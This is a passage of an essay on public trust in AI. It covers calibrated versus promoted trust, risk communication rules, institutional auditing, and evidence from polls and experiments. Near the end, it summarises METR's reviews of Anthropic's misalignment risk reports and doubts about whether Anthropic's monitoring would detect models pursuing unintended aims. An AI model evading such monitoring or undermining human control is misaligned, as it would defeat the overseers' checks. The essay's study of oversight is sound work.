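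A later poll used similar messaging. Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* that the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,522 US adults 65 positive examples of AI in use. The share who said they trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%. The most persuasive examples included a tool that identified more than 130,000 at-risk veterans, a system that caught bank fraud before any money left the account, and software that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis.

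Scribner gives each of these a "bump" of about 55%. This appears to be the share of people who said the example made them trust AI "somewhat" or "a lot" more, which is much less dramatic than a 55-point rise in trust. The poll measured self-reported trust over two days in September 2026. Scribner mentions no comparison group that saw other material and no follow-up, so the increase may have come partly from people giving the answer the examples suggested, and it may not have lasted.

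The poll also did not test whether people could judge which AI systems deserve trust, because all 65 examples were favourable. Learning that software can find pancreatic cancer early does not give people a reason to trust a chatbot's tax advice. Even to decide whether to trust the cancer software, a patient would need to know how often it raises false alarms. The poll supports the institute's view that concrete uses can persuade people. It would have supported the idea of justified trust if people had also seen examples of AI failing and had trusted those systems less.

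### Whether using AI makes people trust it

The institute's plans for training and public engagement assume that experience improves attitudes. The main objection is that the link between use and trust has several possible explanations. Using AI may raise trust, people who already trust AI may use it more, or something else, such as a technical job, may increase both. The institute acknowledges this. It calls the relationship "a self-reinforcing spiral" in the paper's summary, but warns readers in the appendix not to treat the results as evidence that any policy would have an effect.

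*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) also reports an ambiguous link between trust and use. In its survey of 934 people, those who trusted generative AI more used it more often, even after adjustment for age, education and several other factors. But when the three components of the trust scale were analysed together, one was associated with less frequent use.

People who go on to use AI can already view it more favorably than those who don't. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,899 people in Denmark in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024. Among those who later tried ChatGPT, 62% had thought in 2022 that the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who did not try it. By 2024 the figures had fallen to 56% and 29%.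 Using ChatGPT cannot have created the gap, which existed before its release and stayed about the same.

ChatGPT may still have changed some people's minds. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who tried it had become positive by 2024, twice the share among those who did not. But people chose whether to try it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. The participants were 65 years old on average and nearly half had diabetes, so the results may not hold for younger adults.

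*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) gives the best evidence that using AI itself improves people's attitudes towards it. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged one randomly chosen group to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other group to do the same tasks without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

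Because participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or not, prior enthusiasm cannot explain these differences. Most participants were also light users, so the result isn't confined to enthusiasts. But the researchers did not measure whether the new attitudes were more accurate, and there is some reason to doubt that they were. Help with an email is useful evidence about how well AI writes, but people seem to have extended that good experience to questions on which it had little bearing, such as whether AI threatens humanity.

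In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 220 people in April 2023. A short conversation with a chatbot made participants less afraid of it and more critical and realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in some familiar uses, such as medicine, but no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. This is encouraging for the institute because it suggests that experience can teach people about a system's limits while reducing their fear.

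Longer experience doesn't reliably make people careful. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll of 1,501 US adults, 58% of daily users had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. This doesn't prove over-trust, since some of that advice was presumably good and checking everything would waste time. Students surveyed for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) who trusted generative AI more also used it more and reported less reflection. These self-reports can't show which came first, but they are a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of good judgement.

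Wider use has not made whole populations more favourable either. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared Swiss surveys from before and after ChatGPT became popular and found that acceptance of AI had fallen in five of seven situations, including hiring and decisions about releasing prisoners. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found use rising while opinions worsened. The institute suggested that attitudes might improve as today's optimistic young people grew older, but Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favourable towards AI. These trends make it unlikely that adoption alone will make the public favourable, though they don't show that using AI makes people dislike it, since worries about jobs could outweigh good personal experiences.

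The institute has a good reply to the objection about accuracy, which is that people can benefit from AI even if their trust doesn't perfectly match its reliability. If a system outperforms them, relying on it more improves their results even if they can't spot its errors. The experiments suggest that first-hand use can reduce unwarranted fear, and the institute's proposed evaluations could identify which systems people would benefit from relying on more.

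The reply justifies promoting a system only after it has passed such an evaluation, and only for the task it was tested on. It would justify a minister in announcing that a booking tool had cut waiting times by nine days in a published trial, but not in asking the public to have confidence in AI in general.

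## The case for trust that tracks reliability

The Tony Blair Institute wants the public to trust AI more because it thinks many AI systems deserve it. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the aim of raising trust. She thinks trust is worth having only when people place it in someone trustworthy, and that anyone who wants to be trusted should become trustworthy and give people evidence of it.

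She was talking about politicians, bankers and shops, but people who write principles for AI have often tried to raise trust, the aim she rejects. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, found some that called for trust because AI could not "fulfill its world changing potential" without it. One guideline instead warned against trusting AI too much.

### O'Neill's argument

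O'Neill describes three clichés about trust: that it has declined, that people should have more of it, and that someone must rebuild it. She sees little evidence of a decline, because polls had shown the public distrusting journalists and politicians, and trusting judges and nurses, for at least twenty years. She calls more trust "not an intelligent aim" and gives the example of savers who handed their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Too little trust can also do harm. In her 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, O'Neill mentions parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to the greater danger of measles.

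O'Neill thinks opinion polls hide the distinctions people make in everyday life. Someone asked "Do you trust teachers?" could sensibly reply "To do what?" O'Neill might trust one teacher she knows with teaching a class to read, but not with driving the school minibus. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. The figure for doctors doesn't help a patient decide whether to trust one who has already given her poor care. A question about trust in "AI" covers an even more varied group than a question about any one profession.

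O'Neill separates attitudes from judgements. A judgement about one bank manager is good or bad depending on how well it fits the evidence, but a general attitude towards bank managers can survive any amount of contrary evidence. Other people's attitudes are therefore a poor guide to what deserves trust. She mocks the kind of advertisement that says 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. An AI company would make the same mistake if it cited its millions of users as proof of accuracy.

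She also thinks "rebuilding trust" is the wrong task, because trust is something other people give. A company can work only on being trustworthy and on offering evidence that it is. Her example is the shop where she buys socks, which takes them back without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, which suggests that it has confidence in what it sells. An AI company could do something similar by paying for losses that its product's mistakes cause. Refunding the subscription would be much weaker evidence, since a bad tax answer can cost the user far more than the refund.

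Publishing more information is not enough to match trust to reliability. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, points out that people reported less trust in institutions during the years when those institutions became more open. She regards deception, not secrecy, as the enemy of trust, and says people need to be able to trace a claim to its source and check it. In her 2009 lecture, she describes consent forms so complex that doctors collect signatures from patients who haven't understood them. An AI company could likewise publish hundreds of pages of test results that don't help an ordinary customer judge whether to trust its product.

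*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) argues that a trustworthy AI is not automatically trusted, because other factors also affect trust. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people who don't understand a perfectly safe system will either accept it blindly or reject it altogether. O'Neill could agree with both papers. A speaker who is trustworthy and has supplied usable evidence has done what she asks, even if some listeners remain suspicious. Their suspicion would count as a failure only if the speaker's goal were to raise trust.

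### Informing instead of persuading

A group connected with Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication turned a similar position into five rules for writers. Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter published the rules in *Nature* in 2020, and the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential outcomes of policies* lists them. In *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023), Spiegelhalter credits O'Neill with the idea that information should be accessible, comprehensible, usable and open to checking. A Winton Centre leaflet says people should make up their own minds, "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator".

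In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) say that a writer who aims to inform should care more about whether readers understand and trust the evidence than about what they then decide.

An invented advertisement shows how the rules work: "Never touch a poisonous plant again. Our AI identifies them with 95% accuracy." Suppose the company tested its app on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 showed poisonous plants. The app recognised 95 of those and wrongly flagged 45 of the 900 harmless plants, so it classified 950 correctly. The 95% figure is true but is of little use to a walker, because an app that labelled every plant harmless would score 90%.

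| Rule | What the writer does | What the company would say about the plant app |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Helps readers choose without pushing them towards one option | "These results may help you decide whether to use the app, and for what." |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Gives benefits and costs the weight that the evidence supports | "The app missed 5 of 100 poisonous plants and raised 45 false alarms. Walkers without it missed 40." |
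| Disclose uncertainties | Says how far the figures could be off and what nobody knows | "The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. We have not tested the app in winter." |
| State evidence quality | Says how good the research is | "We ran the test ourselves, on clear photographs that botanists took in summer." |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Corrects a likely misunderstanding in advance | "A plant that is harmless to touch may not be safe to eat." |

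A balanced account needs to include the figure for walkers without the app, because the five missed plants on their own would make a useful product look worse than it is. Treating one user's story of a nasty rash as evidence equal to the whole test would be false balance.

Uncertainty and evidence quality are easy to confuse. The range from 89% to 98% reflects the small number of poisonous plants in the test, and the company could narrow it by testing more of them. But a thousand more clear summer photographs would not show how well the app works on blurred pictures taken in November.

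Following the rules takes space. Kerr and colleagues started from a National Health Service text that called COVID-19 vaccines "safe and effective". They added the size of a typical trial, the number of infections in each group, how often side effects occurred, and that nobody knew how long immunity would last. They also explained the fast regulatory review and said that the vaccines do not alter DNA. The text remained about as readable but grew from 289 words to 542, and a short format such as a bus advertisement has no room for these additions.

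### Calibrated trust in product design

Designers of computer systems have moved towards the same goal. Beltrão and colleagues write that raising trust was at first crucial to getting people to use technology, but that over-trust has since become a problem too.

*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, advises designers to aim for what it calls calibrated trust. It says users shouldn't trust an AI system completely but should know when to trust it and when to use their own judgement. One example is an app that identifies plants. If three-quarters of its training examples were plants native to North America and a quarter came from South America, the designers could tell users, so that those in each place could adjust their trust. The designers could also explain that the app errs on the side of caution and will flag some harmless plants as unsafe.

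Another example is an app that suggests running routes. After 6pm, it should tell runners that its recommendations don't account for street lighting. "Be careful on your evening run" would be worse because it doesn't tell them what the app is missing. Designers should also say more when the stakes are higher. For example, a navigation app might warn someone driving to an airport that its traffic data updates only once an hour. The chapter advises caution with percentages, because users may not know what to do differently at 85.8% confidence than at 87%, and a misleadingly high figure may lead them to accept a result blindly.

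Google PAIR also gives a commercial reason for candour. Warning people that a prediction could be wrong may lower their trust in that prediction, but they may rely on the product or the company more in the long run because it disappoints them less. The chapter offers no figures to support this claim. If the claim is false, a company that wants only more use would lose its reason to be candid.

The same chapter also includes advice that serves the older goal of raising trust, on how designers can "establish", "grow", "maintain" and "regain" it. Some of this advice informs users, such as explaining what data the app collects. Other advice could raise trust in an unreliable product just as well, such as making an app look familiar, or showing routes from the local authority's website so that users who trust the authority start out with more trust in the app.

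The chapter also recommends automating more "when trust is high, or risk of error is low". But if trust and the risk of error are both high, users are over-trusting, and more automation would make the consequences worse. The suggested questions for user research include what would increase someone's trust in a recommendation, but not what should reduce it. A separate exercise does have designers consider what might lower or inflate trust.

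Google PAIR relies heavily on explanations, which may not be the best response to over-trust. Ding and colleagues designed their chatbot to respond to over-trust with explanations, but found that corrections narrowed the gap between trust and reliability in all six cases they observed. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that improving an answer can narrow this gap more than explaining it.

### Where the two goals agree and part

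When everyone's trust is too low, raising it also improves calibration. Suppose an app merits trust of 0.9 on one task, and every user's trust is between 0.4 and 0.6. A message that raises everyone's trust by up to 0.3 serves both goals. A larger rise pushes the most trusting users past 0.9, which a trust promoter would still count as progress but someone aiming for calibration would not.

The two goals call for different messages when reliability differs between tasks or products. Suppose the plant app is right 95% of the time about North American plants and 60% of the time about South American ones, but people trust it equally in both places. They need to hear that it works well in Vermont and badly in Peru. After hearing this, users might make fewer mistakes even if their average trust stayed the same or fell. A promoter who looked only at the average would think the message had failed.

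The two goals also diverge when nobody knows how reliable a system is. A promoter can still advertise an untested chatbot for tenants, but nobody can say how much trust would match its reliability. O'Neill thinks it reasonable to neither believe nor disbelieve a source one can't check. The honest message is that no one has tested the chatbot. A tenant could still safely try it on a question whose answer she already knows.

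Even careful people will sometimes trust the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, which requires the trusted party to be trustworthy, from trust that is justified even though the party is untrustworthy. Someone who relied on a medical app because of a clean audit, and later learned that the audit was fraudulent, had justified trust. (The Tony Blair Institute instead uses "justified trust" to mean trust that a system has earned.) When the evidence is incomplete, people can only match their trust to the best evidence they have.

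Reliability can also change after people have made up their minds, such as when a company updates its model. Calibration then requires a new message, which may have to lower trust that an earlier message raised. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities and governments did not always explain candidly why their advice had changed, and people sometimes found the messages untruthful and inconsistent. A campaign with a target for raising trust has an extra reason to keep quiet about an update that makes a product worse.

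The two goals conflict most directly over how to measure success. A ministry that scores its campaign by the share of people who trust AI has no reason to mention a failure. A campaigner seeking support for a nuclear plant would have chosen the persuasive version of Kerr and colleagues' text over the balanced one, since it won more support despite seeming less trustworthy. An advocacy group that counts rising distrust as success makes the same error in the opposite direction. If campaigners were scored on whether people accepted more of AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, they would have a reason to describe failures honestly, and the average level of trust would not matter.

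### Objections to calibration

Critics can reply that no message is free of persuasion. Writers have to decide which facts to include, as Kerr and colleagues did for their balanced texts, and what to compare them with. Comparing the plant app with unaided walkers, for example, makes the app look better. Blastland (2021), in *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, admits that pure information is "elusive". He also thinks persuasion is sometimes right, as when someone shouts at people to leave a burning theatre.

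But some messages are much more one-sided than others, and a writer can check whether any omitted fact would change a reader's decision. Calibrating trust also doesn't always require neutral writing. "Never eat a mushroom because this app says it is safe" is an order that lowers trust where a mistake could kill someone. As Kerr and colleagues point out, a message could contain everything the five rules require and still end with a recommendation.

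Another objection is that most people lack the time to assess evidence about AI. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) goes further, arguing that the public often encounters AI without knowing it and cannot judge whether it is trustworthy. O'Neill replies that people can use indirect evidence. Someone who knows little about computers can judge one by its specification, brand and guarantee, and an investor can rely on a clean audit. Spiegelhalter accepts that most people will take information on trust, but he wants experts outside the organisation to be able to check its working.

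Some people already make rough distinctions about when to rely on AI. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent warned against relying blindly on AI in a legal case but would use it to find points that others had overlooked. Another would never rely on it in a legal dispute.

Indirect evidence helps only if it is sound. O'Neill complains that school rankings based on average exam passes treat every subject as equally hard, and a single safety score for chatbots could be just as misleading. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* warns that experts may have conflicts of interest or not know all the relevant research, so relying on them doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone has to check the scores and the experts, and few members of the public can do that themselves.

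A speaker can also call trust "calibrated" by choosing a convenient benchmark. The plant app's maker could cite its 95% overall accuracy, but a walker who has just received a warning would want to know how often warnings are right. In the company's test, 95 of 140 warnings were right, or 68%. A police force that used the healthy range suggested by Beltrão and colleagues could call the public's trust in its facial recognition healthy without knowing how often the system picked out the wrong person.

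Designers can have this problem even when they mean well. Ding and colleagues' chatbot uses a general benchmark that can determine whether a user is classified as over-trusting until someone supplies evidence about the task. The researchers conclude that calibration should use the evidence itself instead of comparing two summary scores. For public messages, the best protection is to state the task, the test conditions and who did the testing, so that others can dispute the choice of benchmark. Trust promotion avoids the problem only because it has no benchmark for too much trust.

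### Decisions without a known right answer

In their October paper *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more fundamental criticism. They accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined decisions, but argue that researchers now apply it to many decisions it doesn't fit.

They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, but that doesn't settle whether the hiker made a good decision. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking someone more experienced might have been better.

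Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, people can know all the possible outcomes, and either know their probabilities or could in principle find them out. In a "large-world" problem, they can't know all the outcomes and may not be sure of their own goals. Nobody can say for certain which AI outputs are correct, so there is nothing to calibrate trust against. A conversation with an AI can also change what the user wants, which may change the standard. Researchers who measure only whether people accept a recommendation can miss the harder work of deciding what the options and goals are.

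Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, and people have other ways to deal with uncertainty, such as following a rule or proceeding in small steps. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people choose among these strategies and work out what they are trying to achieve. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they acknowledge that their alternative, judging a decision by how someone made it, is hard to accept when the decision ends badly. Most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

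Benk and Sokol question whether better mathematics is enough to improve calibration. They discuss a formal model of reliance that assumes people know how much they value each outcome and update their beliefs rationally. They argue that the model works only because someone has already settled what the decision is about.

Their paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no new experiment. The hiker's case is also less damaging to Lee and See's account than it first appears, because functional specificity already allows a person to trust a tool about distance but not about safety. But trusting the tool only about distance would not have led the hiker to consider waiting for the fog to clear.

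For the general public, the criticism applies to questions such as whether to move abroad. Some parts of that question have right answers, such as the visa rules and the cost of a flight, and people can match their trust in an AI to its accuracy on those. An AI's accuracy on the rest can't be measured, so nobody can show that the public trusts it too little there, and a campaign to raise trust would be no better justified than an attempt to match trust to reliability. It would be useful to tell people which parts an AI can get right or wrong, and that the rest depends on what they want from their lives.

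## The case for trusting institutions to judge AI

Few airline passengers know what keeps a wing from cracking. They don't need to, because they trust the authorities that certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes. Some researchers think people should be able to live with AI in the same way. If so, communicators should worry less about how much people trust each AI system and more about whether someone competent has checked it.

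Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM write in *The Sanction of Authority* that "it is not the public's responsibility to keep AI honest." They would give that job to trained specialists with the authority to enforce their decisions, and they think the public has good reason to distrust AI until such a system exists.

### Why people can't judge AI case by case

Knowles and Richards start from a common account of how trust develops between colleagues. A person judges whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and principled, decides whether to risk depending on them, and then acts. The result confirms or corrects the judgment.

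They argue that each step fails when a member of the public encounters AI. To form a sound belief, people would need technical expertise and the time to monitor a growing number of systems. To make a sensible decision, they would need to understand the risks. To act, they would need a choice, which they often don't have.

People can't use their distrust to improve AI when they have no choice about which system is used on them. Diners who distrust a restaurant can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. But a job applicant who distrusts an employer's screening software can't pick another program, so the software's maker loses no business when she distrusts it.

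Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust "AI-as-an-institution". They mean the system of rules for AI and the means of enforcing them, not the companies that make it. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say such a system needs recognisable signs of trustworthiness (like a doctor's white coat), norms that people can see it enforce, and officials with enough power to enforce them. In 2021 they found AI weak in all three. Organisations had published many ethical principles but seldom said how to apply them, and existing laws on discrimination and product safety were hard to enforce against systems that few people could examine.

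The proposed remedy depends on documents that most people would never read. Developers would record how they built and tested a system, and outside auditors would use the record to decide whether the system was trustworthy. These decisions would build up like case law, so auditors could compare a new system with ones already approved or rejected. Members of the public could still sue, and their lawsuits would help develop the norms.

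On this view, regulators and companies should announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system, even though the news may lower trust in similar products, because the announcement shows that someone is checking. They should also explain what auditors look for and how those checks address people's worries. But Knowles and Richards think that explaining an AI's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that people must vet the system themselves.

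Their argument is theoretical. They offer no survey or experiment to show that people distrust AI because oversight is weak.

### Choosing a tool and being subject to one

Before ChatGPT was released, Knowles and Richards wrote that the general public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". Many people are now both. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a benefits claim can check its advice or ignore it. But if the benefits office then uses an algorithm to pick claims for investigation, the official relies on the AI. The claimant has no output to accept or reject, so teaching her when to rely on AI would not protect her.

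The OECD chapter *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that a Dutch government algorithm led to wrongful fraud accusations against 26,000 families. The algorithm disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. Even if those families had judged its reliability perfectly, they could still have faced the accusations. They needed someone to test the algorithm before the government used it, and a quick way to overturn its mistakes.

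What people in this position think still matters, since it may affect whether they appeal, share information or vote for a government that uses such systems. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies technology in government, says in University at Albany's *Ask an Expert* (2026) that people are generally unconcerned about government AI when it improves services, but that trust can suffer when a decision harms someone. Telling that person that AI was involved may not reassure them, and she wants staff to be able to justify the outcome. This is compatible with Knowles and Richards' warning about explanations, because rejected claimants can learn which rule they failed to meet, and how to appeal, without understanding machine learning.

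Institutions can make only some of the judgments about whether to trust tools that people choose. A regulator can test how well an aircraft does its one main job, but people ask chatbots about everything from punctuation to chest pain. A certificate might show that a chatbot is accurate on most medical questions, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe a particular answer.

### What surveys find about trust in institutions

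The OECD's 2025 survey asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. More people were confident of practical benefits than of good conduct. Better-tailored services drew confidence from 43% and lower costs from 42%, compared with 35% for fair treatment, 34% for openness about where agencies use AI and 32% for protection of personal data.

On average across OECD member countries, 35% of people were not confident of any of the six outcomes. The OECD calls this group "very skeptical", but the label is too strong for some of them. The OECD counted people as confident only if they answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, so the group also includes anyone who chose the neutral midpoint or "don't know" every time. On each question, up to a quarter of people gave one of those two answers.

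The survey gives some support to the idea that people judge AI by the institutions around it. In an OECD regression that adjusted for age, education, knowledge of AI, trust in government and other factors, people who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. No other opinion about government was as strongly linked to confidence. Knowledge of AI had almost as strong a link. People who said they could explain AI to others were confident of 0.74 more outcomes, on average, than people who didn't know what it was.

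But this doesn't show that better regulation would make people more confident, or that confident people know how well their government regulates. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were also confident of 0.39 more outcomes, though emissions policy is no evidence of whether anyone has audited a benefits algorithm. The OECD suggests that such answers may reflect a general view of whether the government can handle difficult problems. If so, people do use institutions to judge AI, but only rather crudely.

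In Britain, Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, published a poll of 2,050 adults in December 2025. It found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, 52% wanted the public consulted before the public sector introduced AI, and 20% would leave such decisions to experts. These last two findings are a difficulty for Knowles and Richards, who want expert auditors to judge AI. But people may be happy for experts to decide whether a system works and still want a say in whether the government should use it.

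### What a public panel can judge

Nesta has tried to give people that say. In its study *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, groups of British adults spent about three and a half hours considering Magic Notes, a tool made by the company Beam. It records a social worker's meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker is supposed to correct before filing. Participants watched videos about the tool and its risks, discussed them and voted.

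Nesta recruited 101 participants to reflect the wider public, and 74% of them thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Another 36 participants were receiving social care, and their votes did not differ significantly from the others'. Across both groups, the share who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58%.

Deliberation of this kind can show what people think once they have had time to learn about a tool, and what conditions they would attach to it. Participants can also raise questions that a technical test might miss. One asked whether social workers so overworked that they needed the tool would really check its notes. People receiving care pointed out that existing notes left things out, and they wanted to help review the new summaries. The participants' conditions included spot checks by managers and a clear procedure for people who refuse to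 be recorded.

A panel can't find out whether Magic Notes' summaries are accurate. The information about the tool came mainly from Beam's own technical testing and from surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots. Beam also reviewed the video scripts, alongside Nesta's staff and an AI expert. Participants gave weight to a finding that 93% of social workers in pilots valued the tool and wanted to keep it. But a social worker can value a tool that saves hours of typing without noticing its mistakes. If the evidence was too favourable, even a careful discussion would have led participants to the wrong conclusion.

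The vote also doesn't represent public opinion. Participants had learned things that most of the public hasn't, and they started out more trusting than the people in Nesta's poll. The rise in trust is even harder to interpret, because participants examined one note-taking tool in detail and then rated the public sector's use of AI in general.

The panel also did not decide whether councils should adopt Magic Notes. More than 100 were already piloting it, and several groups said the discussion should have come first. Nesta agreed and advised councils to consult the public before deciding on deployment. If a panel's vote can stop a project, the public has some evidence that the institution listens. A panel that meets after the rollout can suggest improvements, but it may mostly make people more comfortable with a decision officials have already made.

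### Whether the institutions deserve trust

In the United States, some of the checks on the largest AI companies are still promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

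Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

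Outside auditors are a step towards what Knowles and Richards want, but the accord lacks the enforcement they consider essential. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that it is nonbinding, so a company could miss every deadline without breaking the law. The companies will hire the auditors, and none of the deadlines Reuters reported is for publishing their findings. A private report might make a company safer, but it would not help the public decide whether to trust the company.

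METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has already published reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

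A newspaper could accurately report either half of that verdict alone and still mislead its readers. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. Their conclusion therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

The review also gave the public information missing from Anthropic's published report. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The main benefit of outside review is that people who have seen more of the evidence can warn everyone else.

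The terms of the review were less reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the public knows this only because the reviewers disclosed it.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), a Japanese journalist, reported that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),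 saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR has questioned some of Anthropic's claims. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

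SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards that apply to accountants. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but they don't address the objection about authority.

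Even an independent auditor would need a reliable way to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider can verify or falsify, she writes, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Someone auditing an AI company for this kind of risk must therefore rely much more on judgement than a financial auditor, who can work from established rules.

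These reviews also concern catastrophic risks. They don't show whether a chatbot gives good tax advice or a benefits algorithm treats migrants fairly, though auditors could measure both much more easily.

### Judging the institutions

One objection to this view is that people must then decide how far to trust a chatbot's auditor instead of the chatbot, and they can trust an auditor too much or too little as well.

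Suppose two certifiers that issue the same kind of seal each review the same 100 AI products, of which 80 are safe and 20 are not. The strict certifier approves 95% of the safe products and 10% of the unsafe ones, so 97% of the 78 products it approves are safe. The lax certifier approves every safe product and 90% of the unsafe ones, so only 82% of the 98 products it approves are safe. That is barely better than the 80% a customer would get by choosing at random from all 100.

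Supporters reply that institutions are fewer than AI systems and easier to hold to account. Most people will never test 100 products, but a journalist can find out that one certifier rejected 22 of them and the other rejected two. A certifier with a low rejection rate may be lax or may have reviewed mostly good products, so people also need to know how often approved products later caused harm. A few researchers and reporters could collect those figures for everyone if certifiers had to publish their decisions and companies had to report failures. Institutions also tend to outlast any version of a chatbot, which gives them time to build a record.

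Aviation shows how trust in an institution can be misplaced and how institutions can correct the failure. The US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Passengers had no practical way to discover that the certification they trusted was flawed. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, investigators published what had gone wrong, and Congress tightened the law on certification. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic's models, but unlike an aviation regulator, it cannot order them withdrawn from use.

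## Whether the public trusts AI too little or too much

The Tony Blair Institute wants to raise trust because it thinks people trust useful AI systems less than their reliability warrants. Researchers on automation worry just as much about people trusting systems too much. Opinion surveys can't settle the matter because they don't measure how well AI works. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which people judged AI answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Participants overestimated the AI on hard questions and could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

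### What the surveys asked

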